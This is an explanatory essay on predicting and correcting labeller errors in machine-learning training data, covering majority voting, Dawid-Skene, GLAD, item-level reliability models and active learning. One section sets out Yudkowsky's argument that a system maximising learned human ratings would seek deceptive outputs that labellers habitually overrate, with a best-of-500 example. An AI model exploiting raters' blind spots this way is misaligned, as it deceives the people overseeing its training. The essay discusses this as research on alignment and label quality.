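# Predicting Labeller Error: Human Mistakes as a Modelled Quantity, and the Problem They Pose for Active Learning

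## Labels, errors and the choice of what to label

Data labelling is the work of attaching answers to examples so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. Labellers decide, for example, whether an advertisement is clickbait, how good an essay is on a scale from 1 to 5, or which of two chatbot replies is better. They make mistakes, and a system trained on their answers learns the mistakes too. Organisations that collect labels usually respond by asking several people about each item and combining the answers, which is called aggregation. A less common response is to predict the mistakes and use the predictions. This approach assumes that mistakes follow patterns, so that someone who knows the item, the labeller and the working conditions might predict how likely a mistake is, how large it would be and in which direction.

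Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have not ended the demand for labels. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reported a survey of 144 people in language technology, carried out over the winter of 2024–25. Of the 138 who had at some point run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that the lack of it was still a limiting factor. That is probably an overestimate, because the team had sent the survey to some 600 researchers who had published on ways of saving labels.

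### How answers become training data

A class label assigns an item to one category from a fixed list, a numerical score places it on a scale, and a preference comparison records which of two AI outputs is better. The correct answer is called the ground truth, whether or not anyone knows it.

Class labels are typically used to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. The classifier outputs a probability for every category, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the category the labellers chose, whether or not they were right. If all ads of a certain style are clickbait but labellers mark three in ten of them as harmless, a classifier that fits their labels well will give a new ad of that style about a 70% chance of being clickbait. It will be well calibrated against the labels, meaning that its probabilities match how often the labellers chose each category,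 but poorly calibrated against the truth. Testing it on items labelled by the same people will not reveal the problem.

Preference comparisons train a reward model, which gives each output a score. In the usual version, if replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model's probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. If one reply leads by a point, the labeller has a 73% chance of preferring it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labellers' actual choices. The chatbot then trains to produce replies that score highly, so if labellers habitually prefer the wrong kind of reply, the chatbot learns to produce that kind.

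Irving and Askell (2019) explained in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that one would build a system this way because human values are too complex to write down as simple rules, but people can still judge particular cases as better or worse. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments now enter at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want, from choosing its training data to auditing it afterwards. Some of those judgments are very hard. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of a person who must judge code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Developers can also have a second AI model do part of the judging, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes, but people still write the principles that the model applies.

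Measuring how often a labeller errs requires items whose correct labels the organisers already know. These are called gold items, and the organisers mix them in with the ordinary work to measure or train labellers. If a labeller gets 3 of 20 gold items wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 15%, but the sample is so small that a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%.

More gold items would narrow the interval but would not remove a difficulty that Irving and Askell met when they planned experiments on people who judge debates between AI systems. The most important questions in those debates have no source of truth other than human judgement; if they had one, developers would train on it directly. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not. This is sensible, but it measures people on questions that could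 be settled by other means, and applying the result to other questions requires a further assumption.

### What "how wrong" can mean

An error rate is the probability that a labeller's answer to a given item is wrong. If 30 out of 100 similar labellers would call a clickbait ad harmless, the error rate on that ad is 0.3. The average rate for a whole dataset can hide large differences between items. For example, it is about 5% if the rate is 60% on one item in fifteen and 1% on the rest.

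Error magnitude is how far a numerical answer lies from the correct one. If an essay deserves a 4, a labeller who gives it a 3 is off by one point and a labeller who gives it a 1 is off by three, yet each adds one mistake to the count. The causes may also differ. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates confusion between neighbouring scores, such as 2 and 3, where the boundary is blurred, from confusion between scores that are far apart, where the labeller may have misread the concept. Class labels and preference comparisons often have no natural distance, so their error magnitude means how much harm the mistake does. Picking a reply that contains a dangerous drug dose could do far more harm than picking the clumsier of two correct replies.

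Errors also have a direction. Suppose one essay deserves a 4 and another a 3. A strict labeller gives them 3 and 2, one point too low both times. A second labeller gives them 3 and 4, one point too low and one point too high. Both labellers have the same error rate and magnitude, but only the second labeller's errors cancel out.

### Bias, noise and the average of many labels

An error can be split into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and noise, which varies unpredictably from answer to answer. Averaging more labels reduces the noise, provided the labels are independent, but not the bias.

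Let $n$ labellers score one item whose correct score is $\mu$. Write the $k$-th label as

$$y_k = \mu + b + \varepsilon_k$$

where $b$ is a bias that all the labellers share and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise with average zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the noise of any two labellers: 0 if their noise is unrelated, 1 if it always moves together. The mean of the labels, $\bar{y}$, then misses the truth by $b$ plus the average of the noise terms.

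Square that miss and take its expected value. The cross term drops out because the noise has average zero, which leaves $b^2$ plus the variance of the average noise. That variance is a sum over all ordered pairs of labellers, divided by $n^2$. The $n$ pairings of a labeller with themselves contribute $\sigma^2$ each, and the $n(n-1)$ pairings of different labellers contribute $\rho\sigma^2$ each. So

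$$E\left[(\bar{y}-\mu)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Ueda and Nakano published the general form in 1996 for a different purpose, averaging the predictions of several models. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) restates it as squared bias, plus the variance divided by $n$, plus $(n-1)/n$ times the covariance. Here the covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$.

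If labellers are half a point too generous on average ($b = 0.5$), with uncorrelated noise of one point ($\sigma = 1$), one labeller has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Averaging 25 labellers reduces this to 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, and adding more can't reduce it below the squared bias of 0.25.

| Labellers | Expected squared error, ρ = 0 | Expected squared error, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
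| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a modest correlation. Noise might be correlated because everybody misreads a vague instruction in the same way one week. It would average out over many weeks, but in the labels already collected it behaves like bias. Correlation can also be negative, as Wood and colleagues point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), and averaging then works better than it would with independent labels. Labellers who see the same item under the same instructions probably have more reasons to err together than in opposite directions.

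The spread of the labels around their own mean is evidence about the independent noise but not about $b$. Twenty-five people can agree closely and all be half a point too high, so agreement between labellers cannot replace gold items.

Whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on what one averages over. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split labelling error into a part that comes from the item, a stable part that comes from the labeller and a part that comes from the moment. Their example of the first is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which is hard for anybody to label because it leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. In their example of the second, a labeller without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false both times they see it. In the third, a labeller gets a question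 about Venus right once and wrong the next time because they are tired or distracted.

Averaging one person's repeated answers removes only the momentary part of their error, so the bias from the gap in their medical knowledge remains. Averaging over many people also reduces that bias if most of them don't share the gap, but any error that the item causes in everyone remains.

Chew and colleagues also estimated the three parts on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four labellers decided whether the second sentence followed from the first. Errors varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds, compared with 0.30 between labellers and 0.22 between labelling rounds. The figure for labellers is rough because it comes from only four people. The analysis counted a label as an error if it differed from the inferred consensus, so a mistake that all four labellers shared would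 have counted as correct.

### Choosing which items to label

Labels cost money, so it matters which items get them. A simple method is to label a random sample. In active learning, the learning system chooses which items to have labelled next, and each request for a label is called a query. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes the traditional loop, which starts with a small set of labelled items and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The system trains a model on the labelled set, scores every item in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be, and sends the top item to a labeller. It then adds the newly labelled item to the labelled set and repeats the process until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

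The best-known score is the model's own uncertainty. In 1994, Lewis and Gale proposed uncertainty sampling, which queries the item the current model is least certain about. Thirty years later, it was still the dominant rule among the 33 projects with human labellers that people described to Romberg and colleagues. According to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), its most common form is one minus the probability of the most likely label.

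In an invented example, four ads remain in the pool, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.10 of being clickbait. Their uncertainty scores are therefore 0.03, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.10. The third ad has the highest score, so it goes to a labeller, who correctly labels it clickbait. The fourth ad shares a phrase with the third, and after retraining its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.35, while the first two rise to 0.98 and 0.88. The new scores are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.35, so the fourth ad is the next query, although the model was fairly confident about it a round earlier.

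The savings can be very large. Suppose 1,000 items are ranked by some measurement, and every item above an unknown cut-off is positive and every item below it negative. A system that always queries the middle of the range still in doubt halves that range with each answer, so it can find the exact cut-off in ten queries. Random sampling would need hundreds. These savings depend on correct labels, because one wrong answer in this search sends every later query to the wrong part of the range. Herde and colleagues list correct labelling among the assumptions of traditional active learning, where the labels come from a single imagined labeller who knows everything and never gets tired.

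*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes an industrial use of the method, finding unsafe advertisements at Google. A language model first sorts the ads into clickbait and benign. The system then looks for pairs of very similar ads that the model classified differently, and human experts label those pairs. The experimenters measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources of labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On the easier of two tasks, the larger of two models reached a kappa of 0.56 with the experts after training on about 450 expert labels, compared with 0.36 after training on roughly 100,000 labels from crowd workers. On the harder task the figures were 0.38 and 0.23. The smaller model gained practically nothing on either task.

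I would be wrong to credit all of that gain to the choice of items, because the comparison changed two things at once.

The small training sets differed from the large ones in which ads they contained and who had labelled them. Krause and Chang report that the method reliably beats crowd labels only when the experts agree with one another at a kappa above about 0.8. The crowd's agreement with the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, measured on the ads the system had picked for being confusing.

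### The question and four views of it

Views differ on how far anyone can predict a labeller's errors, and on how an active learner should choose its queries while it is still estimating how wrong the answers are. One view is that different people's mistakes mostly cancel out, so collecting more labels makes up for bad ones. A second is that the probability, size and direction of an error depend on the item, the labeller and the working conditions in ways a model can learn, and that developers should use such a model to correct answers, weight them or decide what to ask. Others reply that much apparent error is human label variation, meaning differences between labellers that reflect legitimate readings or values. A fourth view, which Irving sets out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), is that developers should assume only that people are wrong on at most a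 small fraction of questions, without knowing which, and should design training methods that stay safe wherever those errors fall.

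## The view that labellers' mistakes average out

The usual remedy for labellers' mistakes is to collect several labels per item, which is cheap and can reduce errors. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They paid three cents per ten images, so three labels for every image cost about $450 before bonuses. Taking the majority of the three labels reduced the error rate from about 18% to 9%.

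Majority voting can also be used without knowing why labellers err or which of them err most. It needs no training data either, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose seven labellers decide independently whether an ad is clickbait, and each is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least four of them are:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{7-k} = 0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028 = 0.71$$

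If seven labellers are each right with probability 0.6, their majority vote is therefore right 71% of the time. With twenty-five labellers the figure is 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%. But if each labeller is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 29% of the time with seven labellers, 15% with twenty-five and 2% with 101. Crowds have done worse than individuals in at least one real experiment, which the section on correcting labels describes.

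Voting works only on items that labellers get right more than half the time, so an average above half across all items is not enough. Suppose labellers are right 75% of the time overall. If that is their accuracy on every ad, a majority of seven is right 93% of the time. If instead they are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the ads and 30% of the time on the rest, a majority of seven is right only 78% of the time. Adding more labellers eventually brings that figure back down to 75%, because the majority becomes almost always right on the easy ads and almost always wrong on the others.

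In the labels that Wei and colleagues collected, mistakes clustered somewhat on the same images. All three people were right on 59.8% of images, whereas independent errors at the same rates would have put that figure at 55.8%. The majority was wrong on 9.0% of images, compared with at most 8.3% if errors had been independent. The departure from independence is real but small, and on this task voting gave most of the benefit it would have given with independent errors.

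### Weighting the votes: the Dawid–Skene model

A plain majority vote gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without any items whose correct label is known. They applied the method to patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response is unavailable.

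The model gives every labeller a confusion matrix, a table that states, for each true class, how often the labeller gives each possible answer. With two classes it comes down to two numbers: how often the person recognises clickbait, and how often they call a harmless ad clickbait. Write $h_m(v \mid c)$ for the probability that labeller $m$ answers $v$ when the true class is $c$, and $\pi_c$ for the share of items in class $c$. If the labellers err independently, the probability that an item belongs to class $c$, given their answers $v_1, v_2, \dots$, is

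$$P(c \mid v_1, v_2, \dots) \propto \pi_c \prod_m h_m(v_m \mid c)$$

We could compute the true labels this way if we knew the matrices, or fill in the matrices by counting if we knew the true labels. Since both are unknown, the procedure starts with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote. It counts how each person did against the guesses, uses the resulting matrices to improve the guesses, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Dawid and Skene called this a "slow but sure" way to the estimates. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), a quicker variant, also starts with the majority vote.

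Here is one round on ten invented ads with three labellers.

| Number of ads | Labeller A | Labeller B | Labeller C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | clickbait | clickbait | harmless | clickbait |
| 3 | clickbait | harmless | clickbait | clickbait |
| 3 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 1 | clickbait | harmless | harmless | harmless |

The majority labelled six ads clickbait and four harmless. If those labels are right, A recognised all six clickbait ads but wrongly flagged one harmless ad. B and C each recognised only three of the six and flagged no harmless ads.

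If the ad in the last row is clickbait, the chance of its three answers is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, and multiplying by the 0.6 share of clickbait gives 0.15. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.25 × 1 × 1, and multiplying by the 0.4 share of harmless ads gives 0.10. The probability of clickbait is therefore 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.10), or 60%, so the model labels the ad clickbait despite the majority vote. B and C miss half of all clickbait, so their two "harmless" votes are weak evidence. The other nine ads keep their labels.

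The disputed ad counts as six tenths of a clickbait ad in the next round. That makes A look more reliable and B and C less so, which raises the probability that the ad is clickbait to 83%. Further rounds push it towards certainty. Ten ads can't justify that much confidence, because the votes would be the same if A had made a mistake on that ad, and the procedure would reach the same result.

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* describes the fitted model as a weighted vote. In the simplest case, with two equally common classes and a labeller who is right with probability $p$ on both, the weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This weight is 2.20 for a labeller who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one labeller of the first kind outvotes five of the second. A labeller who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.20, so their answers are useful evidence for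 the other class.

The best-known statistical form of the averaging view already predicts each labeller's error, but it ignores differences between items of the same class. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, a labeller's answer in this model depends on an item only through its true class. The model therefore assumes that someone who misses a tenth of clickbait misses a tenth of the blatant kind and a tenth of the subtle kind. It also assumes that labellers' errors are independent once the true class is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) acknowledges that this simplifies reality but still calls the model a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing.

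The simplification fails on ads that fool every labeller. Suppose one of the three ads that all the labellers called harmless is in fact clickbait made to look like a news story. The model has estimated A's rate of missing clickbait at zero, so it puts the chance that this ad is clickbait at zero. Later models let the error rate vary from item to item as well.

### Networks trained on mostly random labels

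Averaging can also happen during training, without anyone counting votes. The best-known demonstration, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), used image classifiers that are small by today's standards. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues put each image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into the training set once with its correct label and up to 100 more times with labels drawn at random. A tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so at the extreme about 11 of each image's 101 labels were correct, while each wrong digit had about 10. A convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, still classified 91% of new digits correctly.

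A majority vote on each image separately would usually have failed, because with a lead of one vote in 101, chance alone will put some wrong digit ahead on most images. The network could do better because it pooled labels across similar images. Over thousands of sevens, the small surplus of correct labels adds up while the random ones cancel out. In a smaller test, Rolnick and colleagues put the random labels on fresh images instead of repeating the same images, and got practically the same result, which indicates that the repetition itself was not responsible.

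The network needs more correct labels as the proportion of random labels rises. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The second training set holds about 510,000 labels in all.

Later work explained where the limit lies. Let $p_k$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class $k$, let there be $c$ classes, and let a share $\varepsilon$ of labels be wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. The probability that the image carries label $k$ is then

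$$q_k = p_k\left(1 - \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{c-1}\right) + \frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}$$

Every class's probability gets the same multiplier and the same added constant, so the most probable class remains the most probable as long as the multiplier is positive, which is true when $\varepsilon$ is below $(c-1)/c$. With ten classes, that threshold is 90%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that, below this threshold, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, without any correction for the noise.

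The threshold drops sharply when the errors concentrate on one wrong label. If all the mislabelled sevens become ones, "one" outnumbers "seven" once more than half the sevens are mislabelled, however many classes there are. Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven errors, with twenty noisy labels for each label known to be correct, and found little harm until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. They did not test beyond that point. The noise in their experiments could depend on the true digit but not on the particular image, the same restriction that Dawid and Skene placed on labellers.

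### What human errors do to the same networks

People's errors violate that restriction. Wei and colleagues grouped similar images within each CIFAR-10 class and found that the pattern of mistakes differed between groups by far more than chance would produce. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a test with the same outcome on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs.

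To measure the effect of this, Wei and colleagues compared the human labels with artificial ones that had the same rates of confusion between classes but ignored the image. A network trained in the standard way scored 92.9% with correct labels, about 92.1% with the artificial errors, and 87.8% with the actual majority labels. The artificial errors lowered the score by less than a point and the human errors by about five, although both sets of labels had the same 9% error rate.

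The rest of the same results give some support to the view that mistakes average out. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the difference in accuracy between training on human errors and training on artificial ones was only about a percentage point. Some training methods built for noisy labels also nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10. The best of them, DivideMix, which tries to separate the wrong labels from the right ones during training, reached 95.2% accuracy when trained on single human labels, about 18% of which were wrong, and 95.4% when trained on correct ones. For everyday photographs, then, labels from hurried labellers can be nearly as good as perfect ones.

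The harm done by labelling errors depends heavily on where they fall. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found item-dependent errors more harmful than errors that depend only on the class. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise* (2022), Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues explained why and tested their explanation on artificial data. Wrong labels on 10 or 20% of items significantly lowered a network's accuracy if they were concentrated on the clearest examples of a class. When most of the labels for one kind of item are wrong, the network learns the wrong answer for that kind. Errors on borderline items did less damage, which is somewhat reassuring because people probably make mistakes most often on blurry and ambiguous items.

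In CIFAR-100, the label that people gave most often was wrong for the pine tree, shrew and streetcar classes. Collecting more labels from the same sort of people would only have made the wrong labels look more certain.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the regularity of human error to argue against training AI on human judgments at all. Item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, describes labellers' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". On his argument, a system that learns to predict people's ratings as well as possible will also learn these mistakes, so it will predict high ratings for deceptive outputs as well as good ones. A powerful system that maximises the predicted rating will then search for the deceptive outputs.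 Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and maximising such ratings would kill the people who gave them.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, Simplicia cites experiments in which digit classifiers learned from twenty random labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings would cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss of performance if networks can cope with that much noise. She admits that she doesn't know whether the result carries over to human ratings.

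The result for the digits carries over only if the right answer remains the most common one on every kind of item. Whether Simplicia or Yudkowsky is right depends on this condition, which Simplicia herself states for the digits. Yudkowsky's argument concerns cases where it fails because most people would give the same wrong rating to a certain kind of output.

Oyen and colleagues changed a share of the labels in each CIFAR-10 class to the label of one similar-looking class, then trained networks with four methods designed to withstand noisy labels. With 40% of the labels changed, accuracy ranged from 57 to 83%, depending on the method. With 60% changed, it ranged from 12 to 23%. With 80% changed, three of the four methods scored below the 10% that random guessing would achieve, as one would expect if the networks had learned to reproduce the wrong labels. Yudkowsky is right that noise-robust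 methods give no protection against an error that most labellers share.

The results don't show how often people share an error on the judgments that matter for advanced AI, and pictures of shrews are poor evidence about that. They also measure accuracy on randomly drawn items, whereas Yudkowsky is worried about a system that searches for high scores. Suppose a reward model judges 99 replies in 100 fairly but badly overrates the hundredth, because that reply has a flaw that labellers habitually miss. The model will be very accurate on random replies. But if a chatbot drafts 500 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, about five of the drafts will be overrated, and it will usually keep one of those.

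## The view that error can be predicted for each labeller and item

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell, argues that if designers knew which replies labellers habitually overrate, they could ask about those replies differently, show them to other people or leave them out of training. A designer who knows that people often get a question wrong can rephrase it. For example, people may reason better about a risk stated as a frequency than as a probability. A designer can also look for people who judge well. Irving and Askell were encouraged by forecasting research, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept that advantage for years. The remedy they called most powerful was to give up on some kinds of question and stop the AI system from pretending to answer them.

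These remedies need only a rough prediction of error, by type of question or by person, but even that may not carry over from one subject to another. Irving and Askell leave open whether someone who judges well in one field will also judge well in another. If not, a labeller's score on gold items about chemistry is little help in predicting how well they will judge legal advice.

UK AISI's cognitive science agenda makes systematic error a research target. It lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes, and UK AISI asks how to collect judgments so that these have less effect. One idea is to give less weight to answers that people are unsure of, or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. UK AISI also asks whether people who judge AI outputs decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly, as they ideally would.

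In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues put biased and context-sensitive judgement first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Psychologists have studied such distortions for decades, but *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that researchers have rarely applied the findings to judgements of open-ended text. Both papers call for research, and neither establishes how well anyone can predict a particular error.

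When UK AISI's alignment team published its agenda in 2025, a reader asked what error would not count as systematic, given a detailed enough model. The reader was warning that the problem could grow too large to formalise, but the question also suggests why prediction might work. How much error is predictable depends partly on what organisers record. For example, if a labeller makes more mistakes after an hour's work, an organiser who records the time can predict some mistakes that would otherwise look like noise.

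### Skill and difficulty in one formula

The Dawid–Skene model gives a labeller the same error rates on every item of a class. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added the difficulty of the item. In their model, called GLAD, labeller $j$ has a skill $\alpha_j$, item $i$ has an easiness $\beta_i$ that is always positive, and the probability of a correct label is

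$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}}$$

Test designers use similar formulas to score exams, with the difference that they know the right answers. Some invented values show how the formula behaves:

| | Easy item (β = 2) | Harder item (β = 0.5) | Very hard item (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled labeller (α = 2) | 98% | 73% | 55% |
| Weak labeller (α = 0.5) | 73% | 56% | 51% |
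| Labeller who inverts the answers (α = −1) | 12% | 38% | 48% |

Skill can be negative because some people misunderstand the instructions and consistently give the opposite label. The model reverses the votes of anyone whose estimated skill is negative. Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, the fitting alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating everything else, so it needs no gold items. If the organisers have some, they can fix those items' labels in advance, which may improve the other estimates.

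Difficulty affects which label the model chooses only indirectly, through the estimates of labeller skill. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, each vote adds $\alpha_j\beta_i$ to the log-odds of a label or subtracts it. Since $\beta_i$ is the same for everyone who labels the item, for given skill estimates it changes how sure the model is but not which label is more probable. A labeller's estimated skill falls only a little after a mistake on a hard item and rises only a little after a correct answer on an easy one.

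Whitehill and colleagues tested this in a simulation with fifty labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. All labellers were right on the easy images, but on the hard ones good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad labellers 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good labellers to bad as 25 to 1, but these results only make sense if the ratio was reversed, because with 48 good labellers a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

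The advantage over Dawid–Skene comes from modelling difficulty. Over all the images, a good labeller is right 97.5% of the time and a bad one 77%, so a model that ignores difficulty gives the good labeller's vote about three times the weight of the bad one's. On the hard images, the only ones in doubt, the good labeller's vote should get about eighteen times the weight.

In a test on real labels, 20 people on Mechanical Turk judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or were merely social. The difference lies in a muscle around the eyes and is hard to see even for certified experts. GLAD's labels matched those of two such experts on 125 photographs, compared with 115 for majority voting and 102 for calling every smile social.

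Like Dawid–Skene, GLAD fails on items that every labeller gets wrong. However hard an item is, the model gives a labeller with positive skill at least an even chance of labelling it correctly.

### Skill that depends on the item

GLAD also ranks labellers in the same order on every item, although someone who knows medicine may label medical texts well and legal texts badly. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) lets a labeller's skill depend on the item's content, but its model handles only two classes. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to any number of classes with a pair of neural networks.

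The first network takes the item and outputs a probability for each class. The second takes the item and the labeller's identity, and outputs the probability $r$ that this labeller is reliable on this item. In this model, a reliable labeller gives the correct label and an unreliable one picks a label at random, so with $c$ classes the labeller is right with probability $r + (1-r)/c$.

Suppose labeller A calls an ad clickbait, B and C call it harmless, and the first network gives each label a probability of 0.5. If A's reliability on this ad is 0.9 and the others' is 0.2, A is right with probability 0.95 and each of the others with probability 0.6. The three answers have a probability of 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the ad is clickbait and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is harmless, so the ad is 89% likely to be clickbait. On an ad about a subject that A knows no better than B and C do, A's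 reliability is also 0.2, and the same votes make clickbait only 40% likely.

Training starts from labels inferred by a simpler method, such as Dawid–Skene. The first network learns to predict those labels, and the second learns which labellers agreed with them on which items. The procedure then combines both networks' outputs with the votes, as in the example. It retrains the networks to match the result and repeats both steps.

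In one simulation, five labellers sorted short questions into six types, with error rates of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% respectively. Out of a perfect score of 100, the new model scored up to 96.0 and Dawid–Skene scored 90.1. This large gain is not evidence for item-level prediction, because each simulated labeller was equally likely to err on every question. It probably comes from combining the first network, which uses the text of the questions, with an estimate of each labeller's overall reliability.

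On real labels the differences were small. The data covered 800 pairs of texts, and ten of the 164 labellers judged whether the second text in each pair followed from the first. Majority voting was 91.9% accurate, Dawid–Skene 92.6% and the best variant of the new model 93.0%, a lead over Dawid–Skene of about three pairs. The earlier model by Yan and colleagues, which also lets a labeller's skill vary by item, was 90.4% accurate, worse than majority voting.

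Li and colleagues found better support for their approach when they deleted the least reliable label from each pair and recounted the votes. Deleting labels by item-level estimates of reliability raised the score of majority voting by 0.8 points. Deleting them by each labeller's overall or per-class reliability changed the score by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, depending on the method.

They also listed, for each of five labellers, the fifteen items on which the model rated that person most reliable and the fifteen on which it rated them least reliable. The labellers were right on 66 of the 75 items in the first group and 28 of the 75 in the second. These ratings were not forecasts, because the model was given the labels before it produced them. It gives a low reliability to anyone who contradicts the other labellers, and on this task such a person was usually wrong.

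During training, the inferred labels eventually got worse even though the model's fit to the labellers' answers kept improving, so Li and colleagues stopped training early. Without gold items, nobody would notice such a decline.

### Bias and noise in numerical scores

For scores, the same idea means letting the bias and the noise in the earlier equation depend on both the item $i$ and the labeller $j$:

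$$y_{ij} = \mu_i + b(i,j) + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_{ij}) = \sigma^2(i,j)$$

As before, $\mu$ is the correct score, $b$ is the bias and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The noise depends on both the item and the labeller, since even a careful person may score an ambiguous item inconsistently, and a careless person may score every item inconsistently.

Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, fitted a simpler version to ratings of video quality at Netflix. Each viewer had one bias for all videos, and the variance of the noise was the sum of a viewer term and a content term. The model estimated very high noise for four viewers whose scores had been scrambled by a software fault. It estimated the highest ambiguity for a scene with a toddler and a fountain, which was already known to be hard to rate.

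*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that leaves out the ambiguity of the content. It estimates the correct score by subtracting each viewer's bias from their score, then averaging the corrected scores, each weighted by one over the variance of that viewer's noise. Say three people score an essay. The first gives it 4.5, is usually half a point too generous and has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second gives it 3 and the third gives it 1, both without bias, and their standard deviations are 1 and 2. The corrected scores are 4, 3 and 1, with weights of 4, 1 and 0.25. Their weighted average is 3.7, while the plain average of the raw scores is 2.8.

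The terms of the general model need different data:

| Term | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| A labeller's usual bias relative to other labellers | Items that several people have scored |
| A labeller's noise | Many scores from that person, on items that others have scored too |
| An item's ambiguity | Many people's scores for the item or for others like it |
| A labeller's bias on one kind of item, relative to others | Many scores from that person on that kind of item, and other people's scores for the same items |
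| A bias that all labellers share | Gold items of the same kind |

Ordinary labels can't reveal a bias that all labellers share, so the Netflix model sets the average bias to zero, on the reasoning that a tendency everyone shares is not a bias. This is sensible for video quality, because the company wants to know what a typical viewer thinks. If labellers were judging whether a program runs, the same assumption would treat a mistake they all made as the correct answer.

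A single score also can't show how much of its error is bias and how much is noise. The organisers could ask the same person to score the same item again, but people remember their answers. The alternative is to assume that similar items and circumstances produce similar errors, and to learn the pattern from cases where the truth is known.

### Apple's model of search ratings

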